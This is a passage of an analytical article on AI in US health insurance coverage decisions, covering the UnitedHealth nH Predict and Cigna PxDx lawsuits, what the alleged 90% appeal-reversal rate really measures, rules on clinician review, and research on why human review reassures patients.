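In March 2025 the federal court in eastern California let part of the suit continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers have questioned several of its witnesses. The parties proposed October 13 to 15 for questioning the last of Cigna's corporate representatives and October 29 for the patients' request to represent a wider class. A second class action about PxDx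 is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share documents and witnesses. The earlier timetable set the California trial for November 30, 2027.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The suit against UnitedHealth is about a prediction of how long a patient needs care. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that his Medicare Advantage plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023.

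The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used an AI model, nH Predict, in place of physicians. The model estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing her with similar past patients. They say UnitedHealth made employees follow these estimates by threatening to fire them, whatever the treating doctor recommended. They also rely on the plan documents, which told members that UnitedHealthcare's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care.

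InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* recounts an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, a reviewer who thought the woman with the broken hip needed another week could hardly have said so and still met it. If it applied to an average over many patients, the reviewer could have given one patient longer only by giving others less. Either way, such a target gives reviewers a personal reason to agree with the AI, which is worse than ordinary automation bias.

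UnitedHealth denies the central claim, that nH Predict made adverse coverage decisions in place of physicians. Its lawyers call the claim false in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), and the company has elsewhere described the tool as "a guide". According to the 2025 ruling, UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict at all. By 2026 it was arguing that it had not used the tool before July 2019 and that its subsidiary naviHealth doesn't use it for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. The two sides now disagree mainly about what the tool was for.

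In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim decided which claims against UnitedHealth could continue. He held that the Medicare Act overrides five of the seven claims, all based on state law. He let the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, continue because a court can resolve them by reading the insurance documents. The ruling is not a finding against UnitedHealth, because a judge at that stage has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

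Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from finishing the four levels of appeal. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial each time a patient won and paid the few claims that neared the final level, so that no case ever reached a court. He reasoned that if this was true, finishing the process would have been futile.

Under the ruling, patients may be able to enforce an insurer's promise of clinician review. But the sentence in the plan documents says only that "staff and physicians" will make decisions, not how they will make them. So UnitedHealth could win by showing that a medical director made each decision, however quickly. Other insurers might respond to the suit by reviewing denials more carefully, or by removing the sentence from their plan documents.

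In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's internal AI Review Board supervised it (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on these stays. Those records may be the most informative in the case, since they could show whether anyone was penalized for disagreeing with the algorithm. Elkins did not order UnitedHealth to disclose the model's data, rules or source code, so the suit may show how people used nH Predict but not how accurate it is.

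Elkins cited a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth took on naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, so the increase can't show how much the AI contributed.

No court has decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, and Elkins expressly left that question for later. In August 2026, UnitedHealth said that neither side had yet taken testimony from fact witnesses. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer on September 1, gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts, and required both sides to propose new dates for the other deadlines. The earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set December 31,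 2026 for the request to certify a class and about December 6, 2027 for the case to be ready for trial, but both dates may be pushed back.

### What the 90% error rate counts

The plaintiffs in a class action against UnitedHealth allege that over 90% of the claim denials that patients appealed were reversed. They give a figure of over 80% for denied prior authorization requests. Many posts and articles misreport the 90% figure as the error rate of UnitedHealth's AI. UnitedHealth Group denies the plaintiffs' allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and says that it appears to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market.

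Appealed denials aren't a random sample of all denials. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports the complaint's further allegation that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with nothing known about the other 9,980. If a is the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed and u the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, then:

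share of all denials that were wrong = a × r + (1 − a) × u

The table shows this calculation for the allegation against UnitedHealth and for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023. That year, patients in those plans appealed about 12% of prior authorization denials, and about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. The values in the first column are hypothetical because nobody measures u.

| Unappealed denials that were wrong (assumed) | All denials that were wrong, UnitedHealth as alleged | All denials that were wrong, Medicare Advantage in 2023 |
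|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% |
| 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |

So few denials were appealed that the error rate for all denials could be nearly anything, even if the alleged 90% is correct. The rate depends almost entirely on the cases that nobody appealed.

Insurers probably have a stronger case, on average, in the denials that patients don't appeal. A patient is more likely to appeal if her doctor thinks the denial is absurd and will help with the paperwork. In a 2022 memorandum, the inspector general of the US health department found that more than one in 10 denied Medicare Advantage requests apparently met the coverage rules, according to Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?*. That is bad, but far below 82%. But some of the people with the best cases are too ill or confused to appeal, and a family that can afford to pay for the care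 may not bother.

A denial can be reversed even if it was reasonable at the time, for example because the hospital later sent a missing document. If UnitedHealth paid late-stage claims to keep them out of court, as the plaintiffs allege, some reversals would reflect legal tactics rather than errors in the denials.

The 90% reversal rate also does not measure the AI's accuracy. It leaves out everyone whose care the insurer approved, and it covers final denials, issued after any checking by the insurer's staff. If clinicians reviewed those denials, the reversals are evidence against their review as much as against nH Predict.

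The figure is less damning for nH Predict in particular when compared with other insurers' rates. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found about 95% of appealed denials of skilled nursing stays ended in approval. The rate was 97% for requests that naviHealth processed for UnitedHealth and others. The gap is small, and Medicare Advantage had high reversal rates before AI became common. Both rates point to serious problems in how insurers decide on nursing stays, with or without an algorithm.

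### What doctors and patients report

Many doctors doubt that the right people review their requests to insurers. In December 2025, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, surveyed 1,000 physicians. Only 24% said that qualified clinicians consistently conduct prior authorization reviews, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth*. Only 16% said that the insurer's representative in a call between doctors often or always has the necessary credentials. Neither question was limited to requests that involved AI.

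The American Medical Association's *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials* reports that 61% of physicians in an earlier survey, published in 2025, were concerned that insurers' use of AI is increasing denials. The newer survey found 60%. Both figures measure concern, and most of the doctors had no way of knowing when an insurer had used AI.

The AMA has an interest in the survey's results. Its members spend hours on paperwork and lose income when insurers refuse to pay for care, and it campaigns for less prior authorization and tighter control of insurers' AI. Doctors may also overestimate how often insurers deny requests. In the 2026 results, 32% of doctors said insurers often or always deny their requests, while Medicare Advantage plans deny fewer than 7%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because doctors also deal with other kinds of insurance, but denials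 that take hours to fight are easier to remember than approvals. Treating doctors are good judges, though, of whether the insurer's reviewer on the phone understands a condition such as a hip fracture.

Insurers appear to say the opposite. Undark reports that every plan that responded to an industry survey in 2025 agreed that it doesn't use AI without clinician review to deny requests on medical grounds. Both accounts could be true. If a plan's doctors approved a batch of denials every few minutes, the plan could honestly agree with that statement even though a patient's own doctor honestly reported that nobody qualified had looked at her patient.

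According to Undark, a Commonwealth Fund survey found that roughly one in five working-age adults with private insurance said they or a family member had been refused coverage in 2025 for care a doctor had recommended. Among people who had a prior authorization denial, 41% said it delayed their care, and more than a quarter said the health problem got worse as a result. The reported results don't separate denials that involved AI from those that didn't, so they can't show whether AI has made the problem worse.

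### What the rules require of the reviewer

Medicare Advantage rules require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a request before the plan denies it on medical grounds. The reviewer needs expertise appropriate to the care requested, and the plan has to consider the patient's history and her doctor's recommendation. The rules specify what the decision must take into account, but they don't set a minimum review time or require a particular method. Mello and colleagues add that the federal rules on AI don't require plans to have any process for ensuring that they meet the standards.

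California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known state law. It bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make those decisions after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The AI also may not base its determination only on data about groups of patients, which affects any tool that works by comparing a patient with similar ones. A doctor who approved a denial every second would probably break this law, since nobody can consider a patient's history in that time, but a doctor who spent two minutes on an AI-written summary might well comply.

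Later state laws differ in what they require of the human reviewer. Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, bars an automated system from making a denial even in part, but it doesn't specify how carefully a human must review the case. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, comes closer to a standard of thoroughness. The insurer's medical director must review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. That would rule out batch denials, but it would be hard to enforce against a reviewer who glances at each file and agrees with the recommendation, unless regulators check how long she spent and how often she disagreed.

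State laws also don't apply to many patients' health plans. The Medicare Act overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, except those on licensing and solvency, so SB 1120 wouldn't help the woman with the broken hip even if she lived in California. Federal law also largely prevents states from applying their insurance rules to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

A stricter standard for physician review would require a feasible number of doctors. Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests. Spending ten minutes on each denial would take about 533,000 hours, or roughly 270 doctors working full time for a year. If doctors also spent ten minutes on each of 6.4 million doubtful requests that they ended up approving, the total would rise to about 800 doctors. At one second per denial, a single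 doctor working full time could sign all 3.2 million in less than six months. A rule that requires only a doctor's decision allows these one-second sign-offs as well as ten-minute reviews.

Medicare itself is testing AI in prior authorization. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2031 in six states. It covers original Medicare, which has seldom used prior authorization, and focuses on services the government considers vulnerable to overuse or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Private vendors combine AI with human clinical review. The government has promised that licensed clinicians, not machines, will make the final decision to refuse a request, but this promise, too, does not specify how closely they must review each request.

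The vendors earn a share of what Medicare calls "averted expenditures", so a vendor can make money when one of its clinicians agrees with an AI's recommendation to refuse. Medicare Advantage insurers have a similar incentive, because they keep some of what they don't spend. The choice of services somewhat reduces the danger of wrongful refusals. Surgery on an arthritic knee often does little good, so refusing it is more likely to be right than refusing three weeks of rehabilitation after a broken hip.

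The results so far are mainly press reports. Undark cites a researcher at an advocacy group, who cites investigations by the *Washington Post*, KFF Health News and the *Seattle Times*. These investigations suggest that the pilot caused some delays and denials in each of the six states in the first months of 2026. The pilot is meant to refuse unnecessary care, so it would produce denials even if it worked perfectly, and the reports can't show how many were wrong. Medicare could find out by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of the refusals, including those nobody appealed. If it also published how often the vendors' clinicians overruled the AI, patients would have some idea of how useful the promised review is.

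## Why review reassures patients more for some uses than for others

Clinician review reassures the fewest people when an AI system makes a decision that could seriously harm them, as in diagnosis and insurance. It reassures even fewer people about insurance claims than about diagnoses, which is harder to explain. Patients may doubt a reviewer who works for the insurer, or they may distrust insurers even when AI isn't involved. Existing polls and experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

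### What a clinician's sign-off offers

A clinician's sign-off can offer a patient a check on errors, a person who answers for the decision, and attention to her own circumstances, but it doesn't always provide all three. A radiologist who knows nothing about the patient's life may still spot a tumour that the AI missed. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted reply without reading it hasn't checked it for errors, but is still answerable for it.

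How much each benefit matters depends on what the AI does. Most of what a radiologist needs to read a scan is in the image, so a careful radiologist who has never met the patient can read it well. Whether a woman with a broken hip can safely go home depends on her stairs and on who lives with her, and a reviewer who reads a summary of her case may learn little about either. This may partly explain why review reassures more people about scans than about insurance, though the polls didn't measure the three benefits separately.

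### A person to trust

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that patients can rely on AI but can't trust it. In his examples, a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to leave again next Monday, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. A man with a painful chronic illness does trust the family doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Both men expect someone to behave in a certain way, so trust must involve more than an expectation.

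Hatherley finds two candidates for the missing element, motive and obligation, in the work of other philosophers. On motive, Russell Hardin holds that trusting a person means believing she takes your interests into account because they are yours, and Annette Baier describes trust as reliance on someone's goodwill. On obligation, a doctor who accepts a patient's trust ought to do what the patient trusts her to do, and the patient can blame her if she doesn't. An AI system has no motives, and it makes little sense to blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis. People would instead hold its designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician responsible.

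This gives sign-off a purpose beyond catching errors, provided AI remains one of the doctor's tools. Patients then rely on the tool but trust the doctor who interprets its output. Hatherley doubts this will last. He argues that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will be obliged to defer to it, and patients will in effect depend on the AI's judgment. A doctor who approves nearly everything because the AI is usually right can still care about her patients, but she adds little judgment of her own.

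Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, argue that trust in AI depends on consistent performance rather than goodwill. They compare AI to acetaminophen, which people trust after decades of safe use even though scientists don't fully understand how it works. The prostate cancer patients in Chai's survey seemed to agree, since the assurance they chose most often was proof that AI was more accurate than doctors. Hatherley's argument is about what trust is, not what patients want. Many patients may be content with an AI they can rely on.

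### Blame without control

A clinician who answers for a decision may have had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system instead, by putting the blame on the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so operators estimated it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the remaining pumps and made the accident worse. Early news reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that the control room displayed incorrect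 information and that the plant's managers had cut corners on maintenance.

Elish writes about nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, and her objection applies better to some medical uses than to others. A radiologist can look at the scan herself and disagree with the AI based on what she sees. An insurer's doctor who reads only an AI-written summary is closer to the operators at Three Mile Island, because he can't see what the summary omits. His sign-off does little to protect the patient from mistakes, although it gives the patient someone to blame for them.

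According to Sagona and colleagues, when a doctor follows an AI's advice and the patient is harmed, it is unclear whether the doctor, the developer or the institution that uses the tool is at fault. A promise that a clinician takes responsibility may therefore be worth less to a patient than it sounds.

### The fear of being treated as average

A clinician may also reassure patients who worry that AI will treat them like everyone else. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this worry "uniqueness neglect", the belief that AI is less able than a human provider to account for a person's particular characteristics and circumstances. In their experiments, people were less likely to use healthcare from an automated provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it.

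Longoni and colleagues found that resistance to medical AI was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when the care was for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

More of Pew's respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis than were comfortable with AI in their own care. The result about other people's care may help explain this difference, since some respondents may have pictured other patients when they answered the question about diagnosis.

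The result about personalized care suggests that uniqueness neglect can also be remedied without a clinician. A patient who believed that an AI had properly considered her circumstances might need a reviewer less, although without one, nobody would be accountable for the decision.

The experiment in which AI supported a human provider comes closest to clinician review, but there the provider made the decision with AI's help. In a press release from NYU Stern, New York University's business school, Bonezzi advised having physicians "verify and endorse" what the AI recommends. That is a smaller role than making the decision, and patients may notice the difference. In the German eye clinic experiments, people felt more strongly that the doctor would overlook their individual circumstances when an AI had suggested the diagnosis, even though she reviewed it and had the final word.

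The effect of uniqueness neglect also depends on how good the AI is. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider provided the AI is better than the human*, reanalysed the data from Longoni's experiments and found that people preferred the human only when both providers had performed equally well in the past. When people knew the AI had the better record, they clearly preferred the AI.

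Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that they had never claimed that people always reject AI. They see resistance to AI as one consideration among several, including cost and performance, so good enough performance can outweigh it. The American rash experiment fits this account, since its results imply that participants would on average have chosen the best AI without a clinician over the worst AI with one.

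### Five explanations for the differences

Of the adults in Pew's survey who didn't choose AI alone, 64% would accept AI with human review for scans, 62% for scheduling, 48% for diagnosis and 40% for insurance claims. The table lists five possible explanations for these differences, each with a condition that should make review less persuasive and a rough judgment of whether each task meets it.

| Explanation | Review should persuade fewer people if | Scans | Scheduling | Diagnosis | Insurance claims |
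|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | An error could do serious harm | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Informing or deciding | The AI makes a decision | Partly | Yes, a minor one | Yes | Yes |
| The reviewer's interests | The reviewer's employer gains from refusing care | Rarely | No | Rarely | Often |
| Prior trust | Patients already distrust the institution | Less often | Less often | Less often | More often |
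| Access to the reviewer | Patients can't see or question the reviewer | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | Usually |

Insurance and diagnosis differ in the reviewer's interests, the institution's reputation and patients' access to the reviewer, so the 8-point gap between the two tasks can't show which of these matters.

Researchers have paid little attention to why people trust AI in one application but not in another. Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, reviewed 41 studies published between 2022 and 2024 and described this question as "unexplored". Their list of the applications studied doesn't include insurance.

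### High stakes and a decision

Review persuades about as many people for scans as for scheduling, so high stakes alone don't explain the pattern. Stakes do seem to explain what people want to know. Pew Research Center found that as many adults wanted to be told about AI that analyzes scans as about AI that makes a diagnosis, while fewer wanted to be told about AI used for refills. If people consider scans and diagnoses equally serious, something else must explain why review is 16 points more persuasive for scans than for diagnoses.

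People may also judge the stakes by how bad an error feels. Godinho Nascimento and colleagues cite evidence that people accept AI more readily in radiology and dermatology than in surgery, where mistakes seem more severe, though a missed melanoma can be as deadly as a surgical error. Fear doesn't always make people avoid AI. The review reports that people with high health anxiety were less accepting of AI diagnoses, but that trust in AI seemed to rise when people were reminded of death, as during the COVID-19 pandemic.

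The stakes and whether the AI informs or decides explain the pattern much better together than either does alone. Review reassures patients least about diagnosis and insurance claims, where AI would make a decision with serious consequences. Scheduling also involves a decision, but a trivial one that the patient can easily change. Scans have high stakes, but an AI that analyzes one may leave the decision to somebody else.

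A rule that fits eight tasks is easy to find after seeing the results, so this explanation needs support from other research. The German eye clinic experiments provide some. Trust in concurrent review was lower when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features. The patients and illnesses were the same in both versions, so higher stakes can't explain the difference.

Other research is consistent with this explanation. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a German trial in which prostate cancer patients trusted AI more if a physician controlled it. Kühne and colleagues found that the doctor's role mattered about equally in diagnosis and treatment, as this explanation predicts, since both involve serious decisions. However, neither study compared an AI that decides with one that only provides information.

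### Access to the reviewer

Clinician review reassures patients more for scans than for diagnosis, even though patients seldom meet the radiologist who reads their scans. The men in Chai's survey also gave radiologists the same median trust rating as the urologists they saw regularly. These findings suggest that patients don't mainly want to see and question the reviewer.

Access to a human reviewer could still matter when a patient wants to change the outcome. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review over Algorithmic Review*, propose that people prefer a human to check an algorithm's decision because a human seems easier to influence. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives preferred human reviewers more strongly.

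This theory would explain why access to the reviewer matters little for scans. Arguing with a radiologist can't change whether a patient has a tumour, but someone whose insurer has refused three weeks of rehabilitation has good reason to argue. If Lyons and colleagues are right, an insurer could reassure more people by giving them the reviewer's name and a time to call than by promising that a reviewer exists. It would also mean that some of the demand for human review has little to do with accuracy, since a reviewer patients can easily sway may approve care they don't need.

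Just over half of US adults feel they have no say over AI in their care (Fierce Healthcare, *53% of US adults feel they have no say when AI is used in care*), and many would probably welcome more influence. Clinician review doesn't give them more say if they can't reach the reviewer.

### Whose interests the reviewer serves

Hardin's definition of trust suggests why an insurer's doctor might not reassure patients. If trusting someone means believing that she takes your interests into account because they are yours, a patient has reason to doubt a reviewer whose refusals save her employer money. Unlike AI, such a reviewer can have goodwill and take the blame for her mistakes, but the patient may still see her mainly as the insurer's representative. Hatherley sets aside trust in institutions to discuss trust between individuals, so his argument explains what an ordinary doctor adds to AI better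 than what an insurer's doctor adds.

Hospitals and clinics, like insurers, have financial incentives. Sagona and colleagues describe how a hospital could use AI that favours cheaper treatments and leaves some patients undertreated. A clinic paid per procedure has the opposite incentive, and its reviewer might too readily accept an AI's recommendation to operate. If patients thought about these incentives, the reviewer's employer could affect their confidence in diagnosis as well.

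No poll or experiment discussed above varied the reviewer's employer. Pew asked about "a human", and insurance is the only one of its eight tasks in which the reviewer would usually work for the company that pays. YouGov found that as many people trusted AI to detect fraud as to suggest a health plan, which fits poorly with the idea that people simply distrust AI that serves the insurer. But YouGov didn't mention a reviewer, and honest customers may think that catching other people's fraud benefits them too.

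The result could be due to the reviewer's competence rather than the reviewer's employer. Godinho Nascimento and colleagues describe a study in which people trusted a human expert more than AI, but trusted AI more than a human novice. Some of Pew's respondents may have imagined a claims clerk checking the AI and expected the check to add nothing. They might feel differently about a specialist, even one employed by the insurer.

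### Distrust of insurers, with or without AI

Low acceptance of AI claim decisions may reflect distrust of insurers more than doubts about AI or clinician review. Someone who expects an insurer to refuse expensive care won't be reassured by a person checking the software, but she may have had no more confidence when people made every decision. If so, review would have little confidence to restore, because the switch to AI took little away.

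The table shows how this could happen, using invented confidence scores from 0 to 100.

| Invented case | AI alone | Reviewed AI | Human without AI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 10 | 50 | 90 | 40/80 = 50% |
| Insurance claim | 10 | 35 | 40 | 25/30 = 83% |

In this example, people have less confidence in reviewed AI for insurance claims than for diagnosis, but review restores more of the confidence lost when AI is used for claims. Pew's results don't include a figure for confidence in humans working without AI, so they are consistent with both this pattern and the opposite one.

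Americans seem to have little trust in insurers. Sagona and colleagues report that insurers are tied with drug companies among the least trusted healthcare institutions in the United States. They cite research by two of their co-authors, Michael Darden and Mario Macis. Trust in doctors is also limited. The article cites another study in which 60% of Americans had only some trust or less in their physicians and hospitals. The ranking and the percentage come from different studies, so we can't tell from them how much more people trust doctors than insurers.

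Trust in an institution can also carry over to its AI. Mertz and colleagues describe interviews in which Swedish women's trust in the healthcare system shaped their trust in AI for mammography. The link was weaker in Nong and Platt's American survey, where the correlation between general trust in the healthcare system and trust in its use of AI was 0.32. General trust therefore accounted for about a tenth of the variation in trust in the system's use of AI (0.32² ≈ 0.10). Imprecise survey questions would lower that figure, and the link may differ for insurers, but people evidently have other reasons for trusting or distrusting AI.

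Distrust of insurers can't explain the whole pattern across tasks. Doctors and hospitals handle both scans and diagnoses, yet review is 16 points more persuasive for scans. In YouGov's poll, insurers would run the AI for every task, but people trusted it less to approve claims than to identify preventive care. General distrust of insurers could lower trust in AI for every task, but the differences between tasks must come from the tasks themselves. Distrust more plausibly explains the smaller gap between diagnosis and insurance.

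Stories about faulty AI may also reduce trust in insurers, which makes distrust of the AI hard to separate from distrust of the insurer. Sagona and colleagues, for example, repeat the misreported 90% error rate for UnitedHealth's tool. A patient who reads this may conclude that the AI is useless and that the company knows it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A vignette experiment could test the insurance explanations directly. Every participant would read about the same woman with a broken hip, whose doctor has asked her insurer for three weeks of rehabilitation. The researchers would randomly assign one of five ways of deciding her case:

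- AI alone
- AI, reviewed by a doctor whom the insurer employs
- AI, reviewed by an independent doctor whose pay doesn't depend on the answer
- the insurer's doctor, without AI
- an independent doctor, without AI

Half of the participants in each group would read that the insurer approved the request, and half that it refused. Everyone would rate their confidence that the decision was correct separately from their satisfaction with it, because people dislike refusals. The description would give both doctors the same specialty and experience, so that the independent doctor wouldn't seem more expert.

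Researchers have already varied similar features in studies of algorithmic decisions. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) varied an algorithm's outcomes, among other factors, in an online experiment on perceived fairness. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked 267 people to judge the fairness of high- and low-stakes decisions in a study that combined human oversight with explanations and the ability to contest the result. An insurance experiment could include the ability to contest by telling some participants that the woman can speak to the reviewer.

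The basic version has ten groups and would need about 350 people in each, or 3,500 in total, which is about as many as Pew surveyed. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the effect of the doctor's employer for approvals and its effect for refusals. Varying access to the reviewer as well would require more people.

If the independent doctor restored more confidence than the insurer's doctor, that would show that the reviewer's employer matters. If the difference appeared only for refusals, it would suggest that people worry about the insurer's incentive to save money. If confidence in the insurer's doctor was almost as low without AI as with it, while confidence in the independent doctor was high both ways, the main problem would be distrust of the insurer. Insurers could then reassure more people by paying independent doctors to decide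 disputed requests than by giving up AI.
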